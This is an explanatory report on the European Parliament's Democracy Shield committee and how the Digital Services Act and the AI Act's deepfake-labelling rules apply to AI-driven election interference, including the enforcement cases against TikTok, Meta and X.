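# The European Democracy Shield committee on the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's deepfake rules

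## What the committee is and what its report can do

The Special Committee on the European Democracy Shield (EUDS) is a temporary committee that the European Parliament created in December 2024. It examines how foreign states and other actors interfere in European democracy, including elections, and which gaps in EU law and policy let them do so. The committee adopted its main product, a set of findings and recommendations, on 23 June 2026. The full Parliament followed with a resolution on 15 September 2026, by 420 votes to 220 with 26 abstentions. The resolution is not legally binding and does not change the Digital Services Act or the AI Act, the two laws that matter most when somebody uses AI to mislead voters.

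The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU regulation, sets duties for online platforms and other intermediaries, which are companies that carry or host what other people publish. The heaviest duties apply to very large platforms (platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). The European Commission, the EU's executive, is their main supervisor. These companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks to society from the design or use of their services, including risks to elections.

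The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, binds providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name, while a deployer uses one for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. Article 50 sets transparency duties for both, including for deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

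Suppose a campaign consultant uses a commercial voice-cloning tool to fake a recording of a candidate and posts it on a very large platform. The company behind the tool is a provider and the consultant is a deployer, so both have duties under the AI Act. The platform has duties under the DSA over how it handles the risk to the election. A private person who made the same recording as a joke would not be a deployer, though the platform's duties would stay the same. One company can hold several of these roles, for example a platform that offers its own image generator.

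### The Democracy Shield and the committee's mandate

The committee shares its name with a Commission plan that did not yet exist when Parliament created the committee. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had proposed a "European democracy shield" in July 2024, but the Commission did not publish the plan until 12 November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *European Democracy Shield (EDS)*, a page on which its research service tracks the file, the plan is a non-legislative initiative with actions to be rolled out by 2027. These cover the information space, elections, institutions and media, and the resilience of society. The plan also includes a new European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which began work on 24 February 2026, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania”* (2026). Because the plan is not a law, nobody can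 breach it as a platform can breach the DSA.

The European Parliament's *Setting up a special committee on the European Democracy Shield* (2024), a decision of 18 December, defined the committee's task. Its first instruction was to assess "relevant existing and planned legislation and policies" for "loopholes, gaps and overlaps" that hostile actors could use to interfere in democratic life. It then listed fifteen topics, including interference through online platforms, with an in-depth evaluation of how very large platforms affect democracy in the EU. Another topic was hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts short of open war, under which the decision listed AI-generated content, deepfakes, cyberattacks and covert political funding. The list also included "home-grown" threats and interference by actors based inside the Union.

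In the preamble to the same decision, Parliament had already declared that "many gaps and loopholes remain in current legislation", and it told the committee to propose ways of closing them. A committee with those instructions was likely to report gaps. The findings may still be right, but a reader who has to apply the rules needs to know whether each alleged gap is a missing rule or an existing rule that nobody has enforced. Tomas Tobé, the committee's rapporteur (the member who drafts its text and negotiates it), acknowledged the second possibility after the June vote. The Brussels Times' *MEPs do not want EU anti-disinformation body to be purely 'symbolic'* (2026) reports Tobé as saying that implementation of the DSA and similar tools remains incomplete.

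The committee has 33 members. At its first meeting, on 3 February 2025, it elected Nathalie Loiseau, a French member of the liberal group Renew Europe, as chair. Tobé is a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). Two of the four vice-chairs are from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), one is from the EPP, and one is from the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), a group to the right of the EPP.

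Parliament gave the committee a twelve-month mandate and asked for a final report by January 2026. The committee missed that deadline by eight months. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, announced a first six-month extension on 9 September 2025, which moved the end of the mandate to 3 August 2026. Parliament approved a second six-month extension on 28 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs extend special committee on ‘European Democracy Shield’ for six months* (2026). That would extend the mandate to early February 2027, several months after the report.

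### From working document to resolution

Tobé presented a working document on 29 April 2025, more than six months before the Commission published its plan. The document's proposals included a new European centre to combat foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), the EU's term for deliberate, coordinated manipulation of public information by foreign actors or their proxies. The committee also commissioned a study of the existing framework. *Strengthening Resilience* (Bressanelli, 2025) mapped the instruments the EU already had and separated regulatory gaps from problems of implementation, a distinction the mandate had blurred.

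The draft report is dated 18 December 2025, five weeks after the Commission's plan. Tobé put it forward on 21 January 2026, and the committee considered it on 29 January. Much of it was a critical response to the plan. Agence Europe's *European Democracy Shield* summarised Tobé's view of the Commission's proposal as "still too limited". The draft focused on operational capacity, accountability and preparedness, with election integrity at its core.

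Members then tabled 1,655 amendments, about fifty per committee seat, and discussed them on 17 March 2026. The European Parliament's news page for the committee, *Special Committee on the European Democracy Shield*, also lists a joint hearing on democracy and elections in the AI era with two standing committees on 18 March.

Accounts differ on how far the amendments changed the text. EPD's *The European Parliament’s Democracy Shield Report* describes the result as significantly strengthened, but EPD coordinates a coalition of civil society groups that had lobbied for some of the changes and had reason to advertise success. Tobé's summary after the committee vote, in the EPP Group's *Europe’s democracies must fight back* (2026), repeats the January formula of operational capabilities, accountability and preparedness almost word for word. The European Parliament's *Special committee adopts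 proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield* (2026), the press notice of 23 June, puts binding tools, stronger sanctions and platform accountability at the top. The amendments probably kept the report's framing but made its demands tougher.

The committee adopted the report by 20 votes to 9 with 2 abstentions, the count Parliament announced, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs step up fight against foreign meddling with EU resilience centre plan*. The newspaper's other article gives 22 votes in favour. That figure would bring the total to 33, the committee's full membership, which may explain where it came from, but Parliament's own count is safer to cite.

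*Escudo Europeu da Democracia* (2026), from the Portuguese public broadcaster RTP, gives the same plenary vote totals as Mediafax: 420, 220 and 26. A press release from one of the opposing parties shows that the plenary also voted separately on individual passages and rejected a number of counter-amendments. The September resolution therefore may not match the June committee report word for word. The September text, under procedure number 2025/2069(INI), is the right source for any particular sentence, rather than the June version or press coverage.

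### Who voted against, and why

According to The Brussels Times, the EPP, S&D, Renew and the Greens/EFA formed the majority in committee, and the far right opposed the text. The alliance in plenary looked much the same. Renew Europe (2026) claims credit for a compromise among groups from the EPP to the Greens, and in the same statement Loiseau names the far right as the opposition.

However, "far right" is a political label and does not identify who cast the 220 votes. The three groups to the right of the EPP (Patriots for Europe, ECR and Europe of Sovereign Nations) had 187 seats between them when the parliamentary term began in July 2024. Even if all their members voted no, some of the opposition probably came from members outside any group or from dissenters in other groups. Loiseau's statement therefore does not show how any particular group divided.

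The most detailed explanation of a vote against the report comes from Petra Steger of Austria's Freedom Party (FPÖ), in the party's *Democracy Shield wird zum Zensurschild* (2026). The FPÖ was the only Austrian party to oppose the report; the conservative ÖVP, the social democratic SPÖ, the liberal NEOS and the Greens all voted for it. Steger mainly objects to the resilience centre, arguing that it will become a permanent apparatus for monitoring and rating political speech once it has the legal basis and budget that Parliament wants for it. Steger thinks combining the centre with the DSA makes this worse, because the majority also wants platforms to act faster during elections and give more prominence to "verified" sources. Steger also asks who decides which criticism is legitimate and which sources deserve trust.

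Steger also complains about the proposals the majority rejected. The FPÖ says Parliament voted against a general duty to disclose the public and foreign funding of NGOs and think tanks, against dissolving EU-funded fact-checking networks that the party considers ideological, and against a clear limit on EU influence over national elections.

Steger is right that the centre started work before Parliament voted, with a gap of almost seven months. But the Commission did not need that vote, since it can carry out parts of a non-legislative programme administratively. The question of who decides is harder to dismiss, and critics who are not far-right MEPs have also raised it. In *EU:s demokratisköld*, written for the Swedish internet-freedom site Femte juli, Alexandersson (2026) accepts that states should defend themselves against covert foreign operations, but objects to extending that defence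 to influencing how platforms rank lawful domestic content. Loiseau responded to the no votes by saying that protecting democracy is not on the far right's agenda, which does not address Alexandersson's objection.

### What an own-initiative resolution can do

The letters INI in the procedure number stand for an own-initiative procedure, in which Parliament states its position on a subject without a proposed law to vote on. The resulting resolution cannot amend the DSA or the AI Act. To change either law, the Commission must propose a new one, and both Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree to it. Parliament also cannot use a resolution to open a case against a platform or fine one. Those powers belong to the Commission and national regulators, who must apply the law as it stands. A platform that ignores a recommendation in the resolution breaks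 no rule unless the DSA already imposes the same duty.

Alexandersson, a critic of the text, calls it simply an expression of opinion, though one that could give the Commission bad ideas. Some opponents have feared much more. Five days before the plenary vote, Euronews' *No, the EU Democracy Shield won't overturn the French election outcome* (2026) rejected a claim that the Commission's plan was a way to rig the French presidential election. Parliament's resolution could not do that either, because it gives no EU body the power to annul a vote.

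Parliament has a stronger instrument. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of all its members can formally request a legislative proposal from the Commission, which must give reasons if it declines. That majority is 361 of 720 seats, so September's 420 votes would have been enough. But this resolution is not such a request, because those follow a different procedure (INL). Renew Europe is making a political demand when it says the Commission "must match" Parliament's position with binding legislation.

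Political pressure of this sort has worked before, though slowly. Two earlier special committees on foreign interference, INGE and ING2, led to resolutions in March 2022 and June 2023. Von der Leyen took up the idea of a dedicated EU structure against FIMI in July 2024, and EPRS (2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, traces that idea to the committees' calls for a European centre for information integrity. The resilience centre opened in February 2026, roughly four years after the first resolution. The Commission might have built it anyway, but von der Leyen had promised to take the committees' recommendations into account.

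The resolution also shows where a majority stands on matters over which Parliament has binding powers. Parliament is a co-legislator in the current revision of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, where the prominence of "verified" sources will come up again. Its consent is also required for the EU's long-term budget. According to EPRS (2026), the proposed budget includes AgoraEU, a programme through which the Commission wants to support part of the Democracy Shield. Inside Parliament, the decision of December 2024 requires the standing committees to consider the special committee's recommendations in their own work.

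Under their 2010 framework agreement, the Commission has three months to report to Parliament in writing on what it has done about the specific requests in a resolution, including those it has chosen not to follow. These terms may have changed, since Parliament's roll-call record for 11 March 2026 lists a vote on a Framework Agreement with the Commission (European Parliament, 2026). If the three-month deadline still applies, the Commission's reply to the September resolution is due in mid-December 2026.

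## Holding platforms to the Digital Services Act during elections

The law already requires much of what the committee wants platforms to do during elections. The DSA's rules for very large platforms have applied to the first of these platforms since August 2023, and the Commission can fine companies that break them. The committee mainly complains that the Commission has been slow to use this power. Whether that complaint is fair depends on what the law requires, and some of its duties are looser than the political debate suggests.

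### What platforms must do before an election

Article 34 requires a very large platform to assess its systemic risks at least once a year. One of the four risk groups includes negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes. The company has to consider how its recommender system (the software that decides which posts users see and in what order), moderation and advertising affect the risks, and how fake accounts and automation could exploit the service. It must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks before launching it.

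Another of the four groups covers fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, so removing too much lawful political speech is also a systemic risk. *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse*, a report from the civil liberties network Liberties, includes among its election risks false information about voting and unequal amplification of rival candidates, but also filters that mistake non-political advertisements for political ones.

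Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company has found. It lists eleven types of measure, including changes to recommender systems. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026) contrasts this continuous duty with "break-glass measures", the emergency changes a platform makes to its feeds as it sees fit. The objection to these is that one company would reshape the flow of political information without transparency or independent oversight.

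However, the measures listed in Article 35 are options, which a platform's response "may include" where applicable. Alexandra Geese, the Greens' coordinator on the committee, therefore goes a little too far in *The shield for democracy is here* when she calls changes to algorithms "a legally prescribed risk mitigation measure". The Commission can find that a platform breached Article 35 by leaving its recommender system unchanged, but it has to show that the measures the platform did take were inadequate.

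The same applies to deepfakes. Article 35(1)(k) lists marking them prominently and giving users an easy way to flag them, and it covers skilful manual edits as well as AI output. In the earlier example of the consultant's fake recording, the platform's compliance depends on whether it had a reasonable and effective system for dealing with such recordings, so one unmarked copy would not prove a breach.

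Outsiders need a way to check what platforms do. Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, at the platform's expense, and Article 42 requires the platform to publish its risk assessment and the audit report. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other qualifying researchers can access data already public on the platform.

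In March 2024 the Commission issued election guidelines under Article 35. Its recommendations include a dedicated team for each election, staff who know the local language and context, clear labels on AI-generated content, and a review after the vote. The guidelines are not binding, but a platform that ignores them should be ready to show that its own measures work equally well.

The second text is the disinformation code, a set of industry commitments that the Commission brought into the DSA framework in 2025. It is now a benchmark for compliance, and auditors check whether signatories keep their commitments. Companies can still stay out, as X has since 2023, but an unexplained refusal to take part can count against a company when the Commission assesses its compliance. Alexandersson is therefore partly right to argue that the code has become much less voluntary now that the Commission can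 judge companies against it and impose very large fines. According to EPRS, the Commission also plans further work with the signatories on recommender transparency, on cutting off income from disinformation and on labelling AI content.

### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission usually starts with a request for information. It can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for a wrong or misleading answer. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings. This moves the case from the national regulators to the Commission but does not establish that the company did anything wrong.

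During the proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures if the matter is urgent, users face serious damage and there is a prima facie case of infringement. It can also send the company preliminary findings, a formal statement of the suspected breach, to which the company has a right to reply. The Commission can end the case by dropping it, by making commitments offered by the company binding, or by adopting a non-compliance decision with a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

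For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 6% of that, or €1.2 billion. The actual fine depends on the gravity and duration of the breach, and may be far lower. If the company still does not comply, the Commission can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which here is about €2.7 million a day.

The DSA sets no deadline for finishing formal proceedings. This matters more for elections than for most other risks because a campaign lasts only weeks, so only interim measures, or a credible threat of them, are likely to change anything before polling day. The Commission has shown that the threat can work, though in a case unrelated to elections. In April 2024 it announced that it intended to suspend a TikTok Lite scheme that rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the scheme within days, and binding commitments closed the case in August,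 105 days after it opened.

### TikTok, Meta and X

The TikTok case concerns Romania, where Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 after a campaign in which TikTok played a large part. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December. According to Mediafax, the plenary vote of September 2026 turned such experiences into arguments for a stronger European defence.

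The Commission ordered TikTok to preserve election data on 5 December and opened formal proceedings on 17 December. According to its announcement, reproduced in the open textbook *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, the Commission is examining TikTok's recommender systems, in particular the risk of "coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation" of the service. It is also examining TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content.

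The Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess or reduce the risk properly, not that TikTok changed the result, so the case turns on the company's systems before and during the campaign. Even so, it has moved slowly. The Commission had not reached a decision when Romania held its repeat election in May 2025, and in November 2025 Geese complained that the proceedings over the Romanian and German elections were still unfinished. TikTok gave binding commitments in December 2025, but they concerned its public archive of advertisements and did not resolve the Romanian allegations.

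The Commission opened its case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on 30 April 2024, about five weeks before the European Parliament elections. It suspected that Meta was breaching the DSA by failing to deal with deceptive advertisements and disinformation and by reducing the visibility of political content. It also objected that Meta was retiring CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers follow election posts in real time, without an adequate replacement. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to data and on how users report illegal content. Those findings are relevant to whether outsiders can monitor an election, but they do not settle the allegations about disinformation or political visibility.

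The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025 on three grounds: the paid blue checkmark misled users about who was behind an account, the advertising archive fell short of the law's transparency rules, and X obstructed researchers' access to public data. All three can matter in a campaign because they make it harder to see who is speaking and who is paying for advertising. The Commission did not fine X for spreading disinformation or influencing an election, although people often cite the fine as a penalty for disinformation.

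The fine did not settle whether X does enough against illegal content and information manipulation. In January 2026 the Commission widened that part of the case to cover the risks of X's recommender system, including its move to one based on Grok, the AI model built into the platform. It also opened a separate case on Grok's own functions. That case mainly concerns sexualised deepfakes, but it also asks whether X assessed the risks before launching the functions, which matters equally for elections.

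Euronews (2025) reported in November that no sanctions had yet been imposed, and attributed this to pressure from US technology companies backed by the Trump administration. The report of no sanctions was soon out of date, because X was fined three weeks later, but it held up better on election risk. Seven months later, according to Agence Europe, Tobé was still defending the procedure against X, and he told Brussels Signal (2026) that he supported fines. The Commission's online table of its DSA actions is a better source for the status of a case on a particular day, since a case can end in commitments without a penalty that makes the news.

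### What the committee found and asked for

After the committee vote, Tobé said that large platforms, mostly American and Chinese, refuse to take enough responsibility and that hostile states exploit this, The Brussels Times reported. According to the European Parliament, the committee names Russia as the main external threat and says Belarus, China, Iran and North Korea are also active.

In a policy brief for the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, Quaritsch (2025) agrees that the Commission should put effective enforcement of its existing digital rules first. Quaritsch is less convinced about the threat, and argues that the Commission's plan gives foreign disinformation a role that is probably out of proportion to the harm it does. If Quaritsch is right, the most useful DSA work would be on how platforms rank and pay for content, whoever made it.

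The committee report moved partly in that direction. According to EPD, the draft report named only particular laws, while the adopted text supports all EU digital law. Members gave more attention to engagement-based recommender systems, which favour posts that people are likely to click on, share or argue about, and to owners' power to manipulate algorithms for political ends. The text also acknowledges that foreign operations build on domestic manipulation, so the EU cannot deal with only one of them.

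The main demands overlap with existing law to different degrees:

| The committee's demand | What the DSA framework already provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit engagement-based recommender systems | Article 35 lists changes to recommender systems among possible measures | When the Commission can insist on a particular change |
| Offer non-personalised feeds | Article 38 requires at least one feed option that does not use profiling | How easily users can find the option and keep it on |
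| Act against bot networks | Article 34 requires platforms to assess inauthentic and automated use | How to check for a human without exposing an identity |
| Stop disinformation from earning money | The disinformation code contains voluntary commitments | Public disclosure of payments, at least once a year |
| React faster in an election | Articles 36 and 48 provide for crises; the 2024 guidelines cover elections | What the planned protocol will require, and from whom |
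| Apply EU rules to Telegram | General DSA duties apply to its public channels | Whether it is large enough for Articles 34 and 35 |

The demand for non-personalised feeds is the clearest example of a demand that restates an existing duty. In October 2025, shortly before a national election, an Amsterdam court applied the DSA as it stood and ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram easily choose such a feed and keep it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case.

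Responding quickly during an election is harder. In the Democracy Shield, the Commission promised a "DSA incidents and crisis protocol" to help authorities coordinate and respond faster to large information operations. The committee welcomed it and, according to Alexandersson, wants platforms to take "preventive and corrective measures" quickly and authorities to step in quickly when they do not. But the DSA's existing crisis powers are poorly suited to elections. Article 36 lets the Commission require action from platforms only in extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health, and an ordinary campaign targeted by bots may not qualify. The protocols under Article 48 are voluntary for platforms. A new protocol could put the relevant people in contact sooner, but it could not create a duty that the DSA lacks or set a deadline for the Commission.

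The committee also wants the Commission and national regulators to investigate and publicly expose covert campaigns that use generative AI. This seems one of the more practical requests, since regulators can expose a campaign before proceedings end.

The committee asks for an inquiry into Telegram's role in election interference, disinformation, extremism and crime, and for the application of all relevant EU rules. Which rules are relevant depends partly on Telegram's size. In early 2024 it reported about 41 million monthly users in the EU, just under the 45 million threshold for a very large online platform. Unless the Commission designates it as one, Telegram has no duty under Articles 34 and 35 to assess or reduce election risks, however strictly regulators apply the other rules.

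The evidence on recommender systems is suggestive but not conclusive. Geese lists ten studies and investigations, five of them on the German election of 2025, under the heading that they "prove political bias", but they do not all reach the same conclusion. One, by Huszár and colleagues (2022), found that Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries, but found no evidence that it favoured extreme parties over moderate ones. This supports asking platforms to test their ranking more than it supports the claim that engagement-based ranking always helps extremists.

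### Lawful speech and "verified sources"

The DSA does not make disinformation illegal, but it requires platforms to reduce risks that lawful posts can create, which critics see as a route to censorship. The European Conservative's *EU Online Censorship Poses “Systemic Threat” to Elections, Report Says* covers an analysis by the Polish legal think tank Ordo Iuris, which claims that the DSA already pressures platforms to silence political opponents before elections, particularly on the right. McCarthy argues in the Heritage Foundation's *European Democracy Shield* (2026) that the Commission's plan centralises control of speech in Brussels and empowers EU-funded gatekeepers.

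The formal record gives the first claim little support. The Commission fined X over design and transparency, and the Romanian case is about manipulation and paid political content. Neither case required X or TikTok to remove a party's lawful views. Informal pressure is harder to rule out, because a company that fears a fine may remove more than the law requires, and no formal decision would record those removals.

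Tobé answers the free-speech objection by arguing that "troll" farms and bots are not exercising freedom of expression, Agence Europe reported. EPD describes a similar position in the committee report, that freedom of expression belongs to humans and not to machines or software. This argument works for a bot network in St Petersburg, but less well for a person who makes a satirical video with AI, because that person is still a human expressing a view. Brussels Signal reported that Tobé also warned that "if you don't stop this, you are working for Russia", a warning that leaves little room for people who oppose Russian interference but dislike the remedy.

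The committee report includes safeguards that limit the campaign against fake accounts. Platforms may check that a human is behind an account, but journalists, activists, whistleblowers, dissidents and political opponents should keep their anonymity online, and satirical accounts may stay. The committee also wants platforms to correct wrongful suspensions that cost vulnerable media outlets income. A platform could verify that a user is a person without publishing their name, but this would protect a dissident only if nobody could later obtain the identity data.

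Safeguards for posting do not answer Alexandersson's objection about ranking. The committee wants "due prominence" for independent, pluralistic media and "verified sources". An anonymous critic can keep an account, break no rule and still lose most of their audience because a platform ranks approved sources higher.

The two ranking demands therefore deserve separate treatment. Giving less weight to clicks and shares for every post, or offering a chronological feed, is fairly easy to defend on free-speech grounds because nobody has to decide which outlets are trustworthy. Giving prominence to verified sources requires someone to verify them, so the free-speech objection remains strong unless there are published criteria, a right of appeal and distance from government. A general commitment to free expression does not provide these safeguards.

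### Telling risk reduction from paperwork

The European Board for Digital Services, the group of national regulators, publishes an annual report on systemic risks in cooperation with the Commission under Article 35. It is a better starting point than the platforms' own risk reports, which are long, though their length proves very little. The first edition appeared in November 2025. Each edition must identify the most prominent and recurrent risks, by member state where possible, and set out best practices for reducing them. Much of the material comes from the companies themselves, so the measures in the report are ones that platforms say they use, which is not evidence that the measures work.

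It is useful to track one risk over two consecutive years. A reader could start, for example, with coordinated fake accounts in the Board's first report, find the same risk in a platform's own assessment, note what the platform promised to change, and check the next year's documents for the result. If those documents list the same policies and give no measurements, the platform has probably done little beyond the paperwork.

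The number of views that fake accounts collect before removal is a better measure of a platform's performance than the number of accounts it removes. Suppose a platform announces that it removed 10,000 fake accounts in the month before a vote. If those accounts had already collected 50 million views, the platform mostly acted after they had reached people. A fall from 50 million views in one election to 5 million in the next would be encouraging, provided that the attacks were of similar size and the platform had not become worse at detecting them.

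The dates of risk assessments are easier to check. An assessment of election risks that a platform completes after polling day cannot have guided what it did during the campaign. Likewise, if a platform assesses a new ranking system only after launching it, the assessment cannot have guided the launch. The audit may help, but an auditor can confirm that a process exists without testing its effect on voters' feeds.

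Outside researchers can run a simple test of how a platform labels deepfakes. They can collect fakes that fact-checkers identified during a campaign, search for copies on the platform, and record what share of the copies carry a prominent mark and how many people saw each one before the mark appeared. This requires access to public data, so the findings against X and Meta on researcher access matter more for elections than their technical wording suggests.

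## Labelling deepfakes under the AI Act

The DSA covers a fake recording once it reaches a platform. Article 50 of the AI Act applies earlier, to the provider and deployer of the AI tool. They must disclose the use of AI, but the content does not have to be true. A campaign may therefore publish a cloned voice saying things the candidate never said, if it labels the recording and breaks no other law.

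### Marks from providers, labels from deployers

Under Article 50(2), providers must put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text their systems generate, and make the output detectable as AI-made. The mark may be a watermark (a pattern hidden in the sound or picture) or metadata attached to the file. Software can read the mark, but a voter who plays a marked recording hears nothing unusual. Tools are exempt if they only help with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input.

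Deployers have a separate duty under Article 50(4) to tell people that a deepfake is artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, rule out relying on the provider's hidden mark or a notice in the terms of use. People must be able to see or hear the label without special software. The label must also be present when each person first encounters the deepfake, so a label at the start of a long video is not enough if viewers are likely to join halfway through.

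The Commission interprets "deepfake" broadly. A recording can qualify even if nobody intended to deceive, and even if it would mislead only part of the foreseeable audience, such as older people. The legal definition refers to "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events, which the Commission extends to things that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented crowd at a rally would therefore need a label. A court might read "existing" more literally, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The definition normally excludes noise reduction and scenes such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

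Article 50(4) also covers AI-written text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics. The deployer does not have to label the text if a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it, and somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's standard for this exception, the reviewer must at least check the facts, and the exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the article. The exception covers only text, so a newspaper that makes a deepfake of a minister has to label it even if the editor-in-chief approved it.

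If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. In a campaign, this lighter rule covers an AI image that puts a politician in an absurd scene to mock a policy, but not a realistic recording that listeners could take for news, because it is not evidently satirical.

### What applies on 6 December 2026

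Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Shortly before, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to give providers of generative systems already on the market four more months to start marking their output. That extension has ended, so all the rules below apply on 6 December.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
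| Tell people when they are interacting with AI, Article 50(1) | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark the output of systems launched from 2 August, Article 50(2) | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark the output of older systems, Article 50(2) | Providers | 2 December 2026 |
| Label deepfakes and certain texts, Article 50(4) | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI-made sexual images without consent, Article 5 | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |

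Some unmarked material is still lawful. Deployers do not have to label deepfakes they made before 2 August. An older voice-cloning tool could also lawfully produce unmarked audio until 2 December, so a missing watermark on a recording from October does not prove that the provider broke the law. However, a professional who used such a tool to make a deepfake in October already had to label it.

Companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally calls for several layers of machine-readable marking from providers and labels from deployers. *What the EU’s New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes* (Garina, 2026) explains that the December 2025 draft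 proposed audible disclaimers for audio, repeated in longer recordings.

The Commission has assessed the final Code as adequate, but signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Companies that do not sign must explain how their own methods meet the law and will probably receive more requests for information.

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products follow EU rules, supervise most providers and deployers. The AI Office, part of the Commission, alone supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. It also supervises AI systems built into very large platforms. It supervises deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider. For example, if an agency uses a large AI company's own voice tool, the AI Office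 supervises the AI company and a national authority supervises the agency.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is whichever is lower, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and an agency with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

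### Sexual deepfakes: a ban instead of a label

The same amendment is stricter on sexual deepfakes. It bans AI systems that generate, without explicit consent, realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexual activity, even if the output is labelled. The maximum fine is also higher, at €35 million or 7% of turnover for large companies. Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press notice *AI Act* (2026).

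A provider breaks the ban by offering a tool for making such material, or one that users can foreseeably and repeatedly use to produce it because the tool lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider therefore has to make abuse difficult for all users, including private individuals to whom the deployer rules do not apply. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

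No equivalent ban covers political deepfakes. A fake sexual video of a candidate falls under the prohibition, but a fake recording of the same candidate offering a bribe needs only a label under the AI Act. Extending the ban to such recordings would be difficult because lawful satire also attributes invented words to politicians without their consent.

### A cloned voice two days before the vote

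Suppose an audio recording appears on the Friday before a Sunday election. In it, a candidate seems to admit to planning to buy votes, but the voice is a clone and the recording has no label.

**If a campaign agency made the audio with a commercial tool**, the agency is a deployer and has breached Article 50(4). Its employees are not separate deployers. According to the European Commission, a client that merely commissions an advertisement is not a deployer either, but a party that told the agency to clone the voice could be one. The tool's provider has its own duty to mark the audio.

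The candidate can complain to the national authority on Friday, but no fine will come before Sunday. EU market surveillance law normally gives a business at least ten working days to respond before an authority orders a measure. The authority can shorten this in urgent cases, so an order over the weekend is possible in theory. If the tool's provider is also at fault and falls under the AI Office, the national authority can ask the office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The eventual fine for a small agency may be low enough to treat as a campaign expense.

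Private individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media have no duty to label them. The European Commission's final guidelines list this among the uses that fall outside the AI Act's rules for deployers. The exemption does not cover anyone who regularly earns money from the activity or acts on behalf of a campaign. The final guidelines replaced a consultation draft from May, so older summaries of the exemption may be out of date.

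The provider must still mark the audio, which may help a journalist or platform identify it. But no authority can fine the individual under Article 50. The candidate would have to use national law, for example on defamation or elections, or report the recording to the platform, which could act within hours.

Article 50 also binds deployers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will see or hear the output. A foreign operation that posts a deepfake for voters in a member state therefore has a duty to label it, but will ignore that duty. It can strip the metadata and try to damage the watermark. It can also build its own tool from open-source components, whose developers have no duty under Article 50 to add a mark. The AI Act does not require platforms to preserve marks, although the Commission strongly encourages them to.

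A national authority would formally be responsible, but it would have to find out who made the recording and then collect a fine from an organisation beyond its reach, which could take years or never happen. Before Sunday, the realistic options are action by the platform and public exposure of the fake.

### What the committee wants done about AI-made content

The Brussels Times reported that the committee called in June for a clearer distinction between synthetic and authentic content and for action against malicious deepfakes. Article 50 of the AI Act already requires professionals to make much of this distinction, but the duties had not started to apply when the committee voted, and they had applied for only six weeks by the plenary vote in September. The committee therefore had no record of enforcement to judge.

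Existing law also covers part of the committee's concern about AI-made impersonation of news media. One of the European Commission's examples of a deepfake is an audio recording that clones the voices of a newspaper podcast's presenters. But people who fake a newspaper's podcast are unlikely to label it. In *News publishers react to European Parliament’s committee report* (2026), News Media Europe welcomed the committee's call for stronger enforcement of existing digital rules. Stronger enforcement would probably help publishers more than another labelling duty.

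Covert campaigns are harder to address through labels because they may contain no deepfakes. According to EPD, the committee report lists many techniques for faking public support. The committee treats freedom of expression as a right of humans only, so it denies that protection to "AI slop" (cheap, mass-produced AI content). The committee held its joint hearing on elections and AI in March, less than four weeks before Hungary's parliamentary election. In an overview of AI in campaigns, EPD says that accounts with AI-generated personas operated autonomously in that election and published only AI-generated content.

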